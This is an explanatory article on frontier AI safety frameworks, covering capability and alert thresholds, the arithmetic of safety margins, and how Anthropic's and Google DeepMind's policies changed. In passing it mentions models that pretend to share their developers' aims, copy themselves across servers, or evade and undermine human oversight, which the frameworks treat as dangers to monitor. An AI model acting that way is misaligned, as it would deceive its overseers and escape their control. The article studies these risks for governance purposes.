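# Conservative capability thresholds and safety margins in frontier AI development

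## How capability thresholds and safety margins work

A frontier safety framework is a developer's plan that names the abilities that would make a highly capable AI model dangerous and commits the developer to precautions for each. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework a few months later, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write such plans, and some jurisdictions now require them by law.

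The frameworks use different terms, but most follow the same if-then rule. If a model can do X, its developer must have safeguard Y in place before going further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a typical example. If a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use in real time. The "if" half is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The safeguards include misuse filters, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without the developer's controls.

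The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sets out two steps for applying the rule in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if no safeguards were added. If it does, the developer asks whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough to release the model or train it further. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be released. The Forum supports this arrangement partly because it lets developers prepare for future dangers without paying for safeguards years early or installing them too late.

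### Harms covered and activities stopped

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve frameworks. It was published by METR, a research organisation that proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Three dangers recur across the twelve: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automating AI research doesn't directly harm anyone, but developers include it because AI that replaces their researchers, or sharply speeds up AI progress, could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. The AI research threshold is the level of capability at which a model can do either of these things. Some frameworks also cover models that copy themselves across servers, persuade people on a mass scale or deceive their own developers.

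Most frameworks do not cover most other harms from AI, such as discrimination. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the harms they do cover are selected for four features: the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, the damage would be very large, a credible path leads to it, and it could come suddenly or be impossible to reverse. Companies define "very large" differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, compares the definitions. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's is more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic, in a compliance document separate from its main policy, uses more than fifty deaths in one incident or a billion dollars in damage. The highest of these dollar thresholds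 is at least a hundred times the lowest.

A developer that reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready can pause release, internal use or training. Pausing release keeps dangerous abilities away from outside users but doesn't address the risks of using the model inside the company, for instance as a research agent. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework therefore called for a safety review before large-scale internal use of a model past its AI research threshold. METR gives two reasons for pausing training, the strictest option. Someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, and some faults, such as a model only pretending to share its developers' aims, may be detectable and correctable only during training. OpenAI requires safeguards to be ready before release at the danger level it calls "High" and during development at "Critical". At "Critical", it also commits to halting further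 development until it has specified the safeguards.

In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting release, and eight included conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five had published a framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four had not (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral).

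These counts make the field look somewhat better than it is, because METR's tally records that a clause exists but little about how strong it is. Amazon says it will not deploy a model past its thresholds without adequate safeguards, while NVIDIA refers only to mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary". At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and may accept any remaining risk. The clauses also change. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and version 3.4, and the Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

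### Four kinds of threshold

Capability is one of several things a developer could measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares it with compute and risk.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check this amount, and a developer knows it before the model exists. But it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

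A risk threshold directly sets the highest acceptable probability of a given level of harm. Other industries use such thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits rest on long records of accidents and component failures, which frontier AI lacks.

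The difficulty shows when someone tries the calculation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate expected harm for each route of attack as a product:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the same product for a world without AI assistance, add the results across routes, and multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for downloadable weights, because users can remove the safety training. Their result for cyberattacks uses probabilities and release factors that they chose for illustration. They found too little evidence to support a number for biological weapons.

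The fourth kind is the outcome threshold. The developer identifies a catastrophic outcome, describes scenarios that would lead to it, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. Meta adopted this approach in 2025.

Most developers settled on capability thresholds as a compromise between measuring computation and measuring risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that capabilities are closer to harm than computation is, and easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues, writing from outside the industry, reach a similar conclusion. They want companies to decide what risk is tolerable, use that to choose the capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on capabilities. But a capability threshold leaves out how many people would try to misuse the model and how well society could defend itself, so it may be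 stricter or laxer than the real risk warrants. The compromise also makes companies hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold depended on additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Developers must also choose what to compare a model with. Some use a fixed date. OpenAI, for example, measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Others look at marginal risk, which is the risk one developer adds given what other developers' models already make possible. A fixed baseline can leave a careful company at a disadvantage when rivals are careless. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a marginal baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in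 risk add up to a large one. The choice matters for safety margins because, under a marginal baseline, a competitor's careless release can raise the level that counts as dangerous.

### The four parts of a safety margin

A developer that acts only once a test shows dangerous ability has probably waited too long. The safety margin is the distance, in capability or in time, between the point where the developer acts and the point where harm becomes possible. Developers create this margin by setting an alert threshold, a lower test result that triggers preparation or closer study. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds and calls them by that name. Anthropic for a time spaced its tests by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the size of these margins among the ways frameworks differ.

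Whatever the unit, the margin has to cover four things.

Test error comes from the test itself. A limited set of questions, scored imperfectly, can put a model below its real level by chance.

Incomplete elicitation can also make a test understate what a model can do. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability, for example by removing its refusals, giving it tools or training it further on the task. Users with more time may find tricks that the testers missed, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Repeating the same test does not correct this, since every repetition misses the same ability. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison covered elicitation.

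Then there is improvement before the next test. Training continues, and developers add tools and refinements to models they have already released.

The last part is the time needed to install safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protection against weapons and cyber risks can take considerable resources and lead time, and the model may keep improving in the meantime.

An invented example shows how the parts add up. Suppose that danger begins at 60 points on some test. The test can read 5 points too low, and elicitation can miss another 5. The model gains 3 points a month, the developer tests every 4 months, and safeguards take 2 months to install. The alert threshold is then

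60 − 5 − 5 − 3 × (4 + 2) = 32

| Invented example, in points | Growth of 3 a month | Growth of 6 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which danger begins | 60 | 60 |
| Test error | −5 | −5 |
| Ability missed in elicitation | −5 | −5 |
| Growth before the next test (4 months) | −12 | −24 |
| Growth during installation (2 months) | −6 | −12 |
| Alert threshold | 32 | 14 |

An example shows why a developer would act at 32 when danger begins at 60. A model scores 31 in January, just under the alert threshold, so the developer carries on. At the next test, in May, it scores 43. The developer starts building the safeguards and finishes in July, when the model would score 49. If both errors understate its true ability, that ability is now 59, one point below the danger level. Had the alert threshold been 40, a model scoring 39 in January could have passed the danger level in April, before the May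 test.

If growth doubles, the alert threshold must fall to 14. Each extra point of monthly growth lowers the threshold by six because the delay is six months. The developer could return the threshold to 32 by halving the delay, for example with tests every two months and safeguards that take one month to install. If growth exceeds roughly 8.3 points a month, the threshold becomes negative, so no test result would be low enough to justify waiting. The developer would then need faster tests or safeguards that are already in place.

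Real margins are less precise than this example. The sum is cautious in assuming that both kinds of error occur together. It is less cautious in assuming steady growth, because a new training run can produce a jump. No single test measures the ability to build a weapon on a scale of points, and the figure of 60 would itself be a judgement. But a developer that states no numbers still makes assumptions about all four parts, and nobody can check them.

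### Three ways of being conservative

Any threshold will produce some false alarms and some missed dangers, and reducing one usually increases the other. Koessler and colleagues argue for a larger margin when the harm is more severe or harder to undo. They cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Developers have three main ways to be more cautious, and each has drawbacks.

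The simplest is a lower trigger, like the 32 in the example. Its advantage is that anyone who can see the score can tell whether the developer should have acted. But it also guarantees many false alarms. If the test had been accurate and the elicitation complete, a model at 32 would have needed more than nine months to reach 60. Meanwhile, the developer would pay for safeguards against a danger that didn't yet exist, and users would face restrictions. Those restrictions could also hinder drug research, which relies on some of the same biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. If progress stalled at 45, neither the safeguards nor the restrictions would have been needed.

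A developer can instead change the burden of proof. Ordinarily, a model needs no extra safeguards if its test results are ambiguous. Under a precautionary rule, the developer must treat the model as having crossed the capability threshold unless there is adequate evidence that it hasn't. Several developers did this in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They strengthened safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Magic, a small AI company, applied the same principle to development. If its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it would halt further development until the tests were ready.

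Bad tests can trigger this rule as easily as dangerous models can. As models improve, they also get nearly everything right on the quick tests, so ruling out danger requires slow, expensive trials with human participants, which delay harmless models too. The rule can also be too lenient, because someone has to decide what evidence is adequate. Koessler and colleagues observe that firms facing a limit on risk have a reason to produce low estimates of it. A company that judges its own evidence of safety has the same reason to accept weak evidence.

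The third way is to act on forecasts of what the next models will probably be able to do. OpenAI's framework calls for "Critical" safeguards both on models that have reached that level and on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Only this approach leaves enough time for protections that take longer to build than the interval between tests. But if a forecast is too high, developers hold back useful models because of abilities the models never acquire, and if it is too low, the margin disappears just when progress speeds up. Reasonable forecasts vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as plausible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers thresholds feasible for current and near-future models, but finds it difficult to anticipate the right safeguards for abilities far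 beyond the present frontier. Forecasts are also hard for outsiders to challenge, since they cannot rerun a forecast as they might a test.

The three overlap more than their descriptions suggest. The 18 points for growth in the worked example are a forecast of the pace of progress, so even a fixed numerical trigger is only as conservative as that forecast. All three also leave open who should bear the consequences of a mistake. A false alarm loses the developer revenue and deprives its customers of a useful product, while a missed danger mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and better incentives to get it right.

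## Anthropic's compute buffer, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first developer to put a number on its safety margin. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, set a sixfold margin, measured in effective compute. Anthropic dropped the number thirteen months later, after admitting that it could not measure the margin with any confidence.

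### Effective compute and the test interval

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A model would belong at level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to protect the weights of any level 3 model against theft by criminals and terrorists, and to pause training if a model was about to reach level 3 before that protection was ready.

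A model could pass level 3 during training before testers knew, because developers train models in a few discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and serious tests are slow. Anthropic therefore planned to make its tests trigger below level 3, and to run them often enough that no model could go from below the trigger point to level 3 between tests.

It measured that gap in effective compute, which is roughly the computation needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvements in technique. If a better algorithm lets a run of 10 units match a model that would once have taken 30, the run's effective compute is 30. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so Anthropic proposed to infer it from performance, such as how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

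Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. A model that only just reached the alert threshold would need six times its effective compute to reach level 3 and become dangerous. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic described regular testing as compute increased as one of the policy's two major components. Google DeepMind adopted a similar compute interval the next year.

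### Where the 6x came from

Anthropic's only published justification for the 6x buffer is a parenthetical remark that it is "larger than our 4x evaluation interval". The reasoning seems to be that a model just short of the alert threshold is 6x below the dangerous level and may gain 4x by the next test, which leaves 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5x for further training during testing. Anthropic didn't derive the 1.5x from how long the tests took, and it made no separate allowance for test error. It needed no allowance for installing safeguards, because it would stop training until they were in place.

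The buffer's link to the tests was even weaker. For self-replication, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to a piece of web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the alert. Anthropic called this 50% mark conservative and wrote that it implemented the safety buffer, but gave no calculation connecting it to a sixfold difference in compute. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic defined level 3 itself as a 50% success rate on these tasks, so any margin between the alert and level 3 had to come from counting one success in ten tries as a pass.

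Five is also a very small number of tasks. If a model could pass exactly half of all tasks of this kind, and the five were a random sample, it would have a 50% chance of passing two or fewer and so not triggering the alert.

The board of directors had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. But if a model triggered a test, Anthropic itself would analyse whether the test had been too cautious. It could then write a new test and resume training once it had updated the policy.

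### The buffer in months

Because growth compounds, converting the buffer into time takes logarithms. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a 6x buffer lasts

12 × log 6 ÷ log g months

At growth of 9x a year, the buffer lasts about 9.8 months, and at 81x it lasts about 4.9 months. These rates are illustrations, and Anthropic's own estimate falls between them. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) put average growth from 2018 to early 2024 at about 35x a year. This is the product of 4.2x from larger training runs, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements made after training, though the policy labelled the 3x an informal estimate.

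| Yearly growth in effective compute | 6x buffer lasts | 4x test interval lasts | Remaining 1.5x lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 12x (Anthropic's estimate without gains after training) | 8.7 months | 6.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 35x (Anthropic's full estimate) | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 81x | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

At Anthropic's full estimate, testers would have had about six weeks to finish testing before a model that kept improving reached level 3. These figures are averages, and a single large training run can deliver much of a year's growth at once, so the promise to test during a run mattered more than the testing schedule.

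### Gains after training

A model can become more capable without another large training run. Its developer, a customer or a thief can give it a web browser, write better prompts, run it inside software that lets it work as an agent, or fine-tune it briefly on examples of a task. These changes add little or nothing to training computation, yet they bring the model closer to the capability threshold. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra training computation would have produced the same gains, which allows them to be compared with Anthropic's buffer.

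In one case from the review, researchers fine-tuned a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times more computation to train, on tests of facts and mathematics. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. In another case, GPT-3.5 running inside agent software did better on a coding test than GPT-4 with basic prompting, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times more computation to train. The agent needed about 80 times more computation per problem. Most of the techniques in the review improved performance more than a 5x increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20x increase would. The one-time computation needed to add a technique was typically under 1% of that used for training.

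A model 6x below the danger threshold has only 1.2x left after a 5x gain, and is more than three times past the threshold after a 20x gain. This is the worst case, because it requires a technique that the testers hadn't already tried and that helps with the dangerous task itself. A calculator, for example, would be little help in growing a pathogen. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, because they ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers by researchers who may have picked flattering benchmarks. They also suspected that combining several techniques gains much less than the product of their separate effects.

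Anthropic had allowed for some of this in version 1.0, which counted a model as level 3 if techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training could give it level 3 capabilities. This rule covered only techniques that Anthropic's testers knew about, but Davidson and colleagues expected new ones to appear. They cited Anthropic's buffer as a way to allow for them.

Their figures predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gains after training scale much further with these models, because users can often get better results by letting them compute for longer.

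Newer measurements of training computation and algorithms suggest that Anthropic's estimates were, if anything, low. Anthropic's figure of 4.2x for larger training runs came from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended summarizing the trend as 4x to 5x a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5x a year since 2020.

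The difference is larger for algorithms. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025, estimates how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. The median rate across ability levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 60x. The author expected about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x, compared with the 2.8x in Anthropic's calculation. The comparison is loose because matching an ability that someone has already achieved may be easier than advancing the frontier.

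Multiplying Epoch AI's 5x by the central estimate of 20x gives 100x a year. At that rate, a 6x buffer lasts 4.7 months, with a range of about three to nine months across the interval. Growth in training runs may also slow, because training computation can't outpace the supply of chips indefinitely. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen only about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

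### The October 2024 review

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy when it released version 2.0 on 15 October 2024. The review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on a running page of policy updates, lists four shortfalls.

Two lapses were procedural. Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it replaced the placeholder self-replication tasks without updating the policy. Neither reduced the margin much. If effective compute grows 35x a year, it grows about 3% in three days.

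The third was that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantially understating its models' abilities to be low. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that step-by-step prompting alone was worth more than 9x on many benchmarks, though other data gave much lower figures. If the higher estimate applied to a dangerous task, a test without that technique would understate the model's ability by more than the whole buffer.

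Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who compares AI companies' safety commitments, disputed Anthropic's judgement in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He cited an earlier report on Claude 3, in which Anthropic's testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. An Anthropic employee answered that the under-elicitation was significant, but that the model was too far below the thresholds for better elicitation to close the gap. Stein-Perlman had accepted that crossing a threshold was unlikely. The employee's reply is plausible for the models of 2024, but it is circular as a general defence, because Anthropic used the same kind of tests to estimate the distance to the thresholds. The defence would also fail once a model came close to a threshold.

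The fourth shortfall was that Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain, which it didn't name, to establish the 6x buffer it had published. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and accepted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

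### "Sufficiently far away"

Version 2.0 replaced the 6x buffer with a precautionary rule. Anthropic would add the stronger safeguards unless staff could make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far away" from each capability threshold. In the change log, Anthropic called a precise buffer "an aspirational goal" and said the science of testing was not yet mature enough for one.

Testing now had two stages. A preliminary check established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. It was if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated, double the old three months. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. A model that met either condition went on to a comprehensive assessment, in which staff had to

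- map the most likely and most serious routes to harm
- run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that researchers with an attacker's resources, working on a version without safety training, could not get sufficiently useful results
- forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next round

The forecast now served the buffer's purpose. Staff also had to leave some safety margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service in the months after testing, although Anthropic said such effects were very difficult to estimate.

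By Anthropic's own growth figures, a 6x buffer would no longer be enough with the longer interval. Under version 1.0, a model could gain almost 4x from training and, at 3x a year, another 1.3x from three months of later improvements before a new test was due, for a total of about 5.3x. With six months of later improvements, the total is about 6.9x. A model exactly 6x below a threshold could therefore cross it without becoming "notably more capable" under version 2.0. Staff might avoid this by requiring a larger distance, and the official in charge of the policy could order a full assessment at any time, but the policy no longer set a minimum distance that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

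The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, but needed neither body's approval. The board also stopped approving the tests in advance. Anthropic said that its most accurate tests changed too often for that, and that tests fixed beforehand could miss new dangers or be too strict.

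Version 2.0 also moved some thresholds. The ability to carry out a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks no longer triggered level 3 safeguards by itself, but became a checkpoint that led to further testing and faster preparation. The new AI research threshold was much higher. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or if it compressed two years of progress into one, raising the annual rate from about 35x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a 6x buffer would last three months, half the new test interval.

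Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.2, in May, exempted level 3 security from having to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the text of version 2.2, leaves the test triggers and informal forecasts unchanged and still gives no figure for the buffer. The company replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

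### Critics of the change

Many of the objections in October 2024 came from readers who had wanted the policy to bind Anthropic. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, wrote that safeguards had once depended on test results and now depended on the personal judgement of two executives, one of whom, as chief executive, had a strong incentive to release models. Another reader checked version 1.0 and found that it had not fully specified its tests either, nor required Anthropic to design them before a training run. The commenter withdrew that part of the complaint but kept the rest, arguing that the old rule at least had the form of a trigger, such as passing half the tasks, whereas the new one depended on an internal process that outsiders could not see.

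Stein-Perlman's objections in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* were narrower. He thought six months between full tests was adequate for the time being, but expected that interval to become uncomfortable as models got closer to danger and progress sped up. He also noted that Anthropic promised preliminary checks only "routinely". If one check took place after five and a half months and the next came two months later, a full assessment could start well past the six-month mark.

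Anthropic argued that the rigid three-month schedule had made its tests worse by forcing teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It said the longer interval was meant to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The three-day delay supports this to some extent, because the teams had used the time to improve their elicitation. Frequent tests reduce the margin needed for growth between tests, and careful tests reduce the margin needed for missed ability, but a fixed staff can't maximise both.

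This explains why Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests better than it explains why it gave no figure for the buffer. Teams that need more time between tests also need a larger buffer, and Anthropic had enough information to estimate its size roughly. At 35x a year, growth over six months plus the month allowed for testing comes to about 8x. Anthropic could have published 8x as an assumption and invited criticism. The critics overstated how much precision was lost, since Anthropic had never shown that its tests triggered 6x early.

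Some of them decided that they could accept flexible rules if outsiders checked how Anthropic applied the rules. Anthropic committed to a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions about a model were right. One participant in the forum discussion, apparently from Anthropic, doubted that any third party could yet carry out a full audit. A METR staff member replied that METR's capacity was limited, but that the bigger obstacle was whether companies would share access and information.

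## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google DeepMind distinguishes warning levels from dangerous ones more openly than other developers do. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, sets an alert threshold below each capability threshold. Like Anthropic, the company began with a sixfold margin in effective compute and soon withdrew the number, but it kept the alert thresholds. Gemini models have since reached two of them.

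### Critical levels and early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. The 2024 framework had seven critical levels. A model would reach one if it could rent hardware and run copies of itself on it, and another if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

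Early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a critical level. The alert threshold is the result at which the model might reach that level before the next round of tests. Under the current rules, when a model reaches this threshold, staff study it more closely, consult outside experts if they see a need, and write a response plan, which usually includes safeguards.

In the first version, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests to raise the alert while a model was still more than a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the critical level.

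That made the margin equal to the interval between tests, whereas Anthropic had paired a 6x margin with a 4x interval. With equal values, a model just short of the alert threshold could gain 6x from a new training run and, by Anthropic's estimate, another 1.3x from three months of later improvements. The combined gain of about 7.9x could carry it past the critical level before the next test. Google DeepMind could have avoided this by making the tests trigger earlier, but the framework contained no calculation linking test scores to distances in compute.

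### From numbers to discretion

| Version | Timing of full tests | Size of the margin | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | At least 6x or three months | Put release or development on hold, or take other steps, such as more precise tests |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and after exceptional jumps | No figure; company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold | May put release or development on hold |
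| 3.0, September 2025 | Before a new model's first external release, then after material gains | As in 2.0 | No external release past a critical level without internal approval; no mention of a hold on development |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | As in 2.0; company may also update an alert threshold that a model has reached | As in 3.0 |

Google DeepMind had planned to put version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* into practice by early 2025. On 4 February 2025 it published version 2.0 (2025), which dropped the numbers that set the fixed interval.

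Version 2.0 added a sentence stating that Google DeepMind "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. Every later version has kept this sentence with small changes. It permits the company to respond to faster progress but doesn't require it to. None of the later versions gives the size of the buffer or a rate of progress that would call for a change.

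In September 2025, version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called for Google DeepMind to fully assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if their abilities had materially improved. The alert threshold was still meant to catch any model that could reach a critical level before the next assessment, but the time to that assessment now depended on the release schedule. Outsiders can't check whether an alert threshold is low enough without knowing this interval. The company has tested fairly often in practice, publishing full assessments in August and November 2025 and February 2026, about three months apart.

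Google DeepMind also weakened its commitment to stop. In 2024, if a model reached an alert threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would put release or development on hold, or use other protocols to keep the model from reaching a critical level unprotected. By version 3.0, it had removed the sentence about a hold. It still barred external release of a model past a critical level unless internal reviewers accepted the case for its safety. For further development, it required only adequate protection of the weights. It could judge that protection adequate if it matched what other developers applied to similar models, so a rival's weak security could lower the standard.

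Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows Google DeepMind's response plan to include updating an alert threshold that a model has reached, if staff judge that the model is still distant from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Earlier versions mentioned adjustments only for progress that was too fast, which would mean lowering the threshold. Now the company can also raise it after a model reaches it. This has a sound technical basis, because once models can complete almost all of a test, it can no longer measure how far they are from the critical level. But raising the threshold also turns off the alert, and the framework doesn't require the company to announce the change.

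### Tracked levels

Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. A tracked level, unlike an alert threshold, marks a danger that is already present. The framework has two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that could escape human oversight. The three thresholds for weapons compare as follows.

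| | Alert threshold | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The model may reach the critical level before the next assessment | Its help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | Its help to the same people adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Response | Closer study and a response plan, usually with safeguards | Misuse safeguards, and internal approval of the remaining risk before external release | The same, plus a safety case |
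| Protection of weights | No set level | Whatever Google DeepMind judges adequate | Security Level 2+ recommended |

A safety case is a reasoned argument, open to assessment, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Security Level 2+ adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second level of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. These defences include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a round-the-clock search for intruders.

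*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they require action before a risk becomes severe. It objects that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google DeepMind doesn't explain. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have put numbers on severe harm. Without a number, Google DeepMind's staff have wide latitude to decide which level a model has reached.

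The tracked level for escaping oversight applies when a model understands its own situation and evades basic oversight well enough that developers cannot rule out it significantly undermining human control. Version 3.0 used almost the same words for a critical level, but only as an illustration, with no effect on release decisions. The tracked level now has practical consequences, including periodic risk assessments that cover internal use. However, Google DeepMind has moved this danger from its "severe" category to its "significant" one and dropped a second level, for models that could undermine control even while someone monitored their reasoning.

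Google DeepMind has no tracked level for cyberattacks, although this was the only field in which Gemini models were above an alert threshold when version 3.1 came out.

### Alerts and safeguards

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach an alert threshold, the one for cyberattacks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published in August. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the company's public commitments. The card's test results come from later variants, so they do not show whether the March version had also reached the threshold. The company responded to the alert by adding safeguards and testing more often.

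Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which works through several lines of thought in parallel, reached a second alert threshold, for weapons. Fifteen experts, eight internal and seven external, tried to get the model to help with the steps of an attack. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web search with some steps, but it did not consistently get them past every major obstacle. Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so as a precaution it added filters, monitoring, human review of suspicious use and penalties for abusive accounts before launch. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case.

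This is the clearest instance of an alert leading to action. The company added safeguards before the release and before there was proof of danger, and it already had the security required for the critical level. It said it acted because it was uncertain, while noting that real attacks also require materials and practical skills that a model can't supply.

Three months later, the weapons alert no longer applied, and Google DeepMind had redefined the critical level in version 3.0 of its framework. The old definition covered models that substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one is based on expected harm and includes attackers with moderate resources. Google DeepMind stated in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had shown Deep Think to be below the critical level. It added that Gemini 3 Pro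 did not reach the alert threshold under the new framework, which it considered better "calibrated to real world harm".

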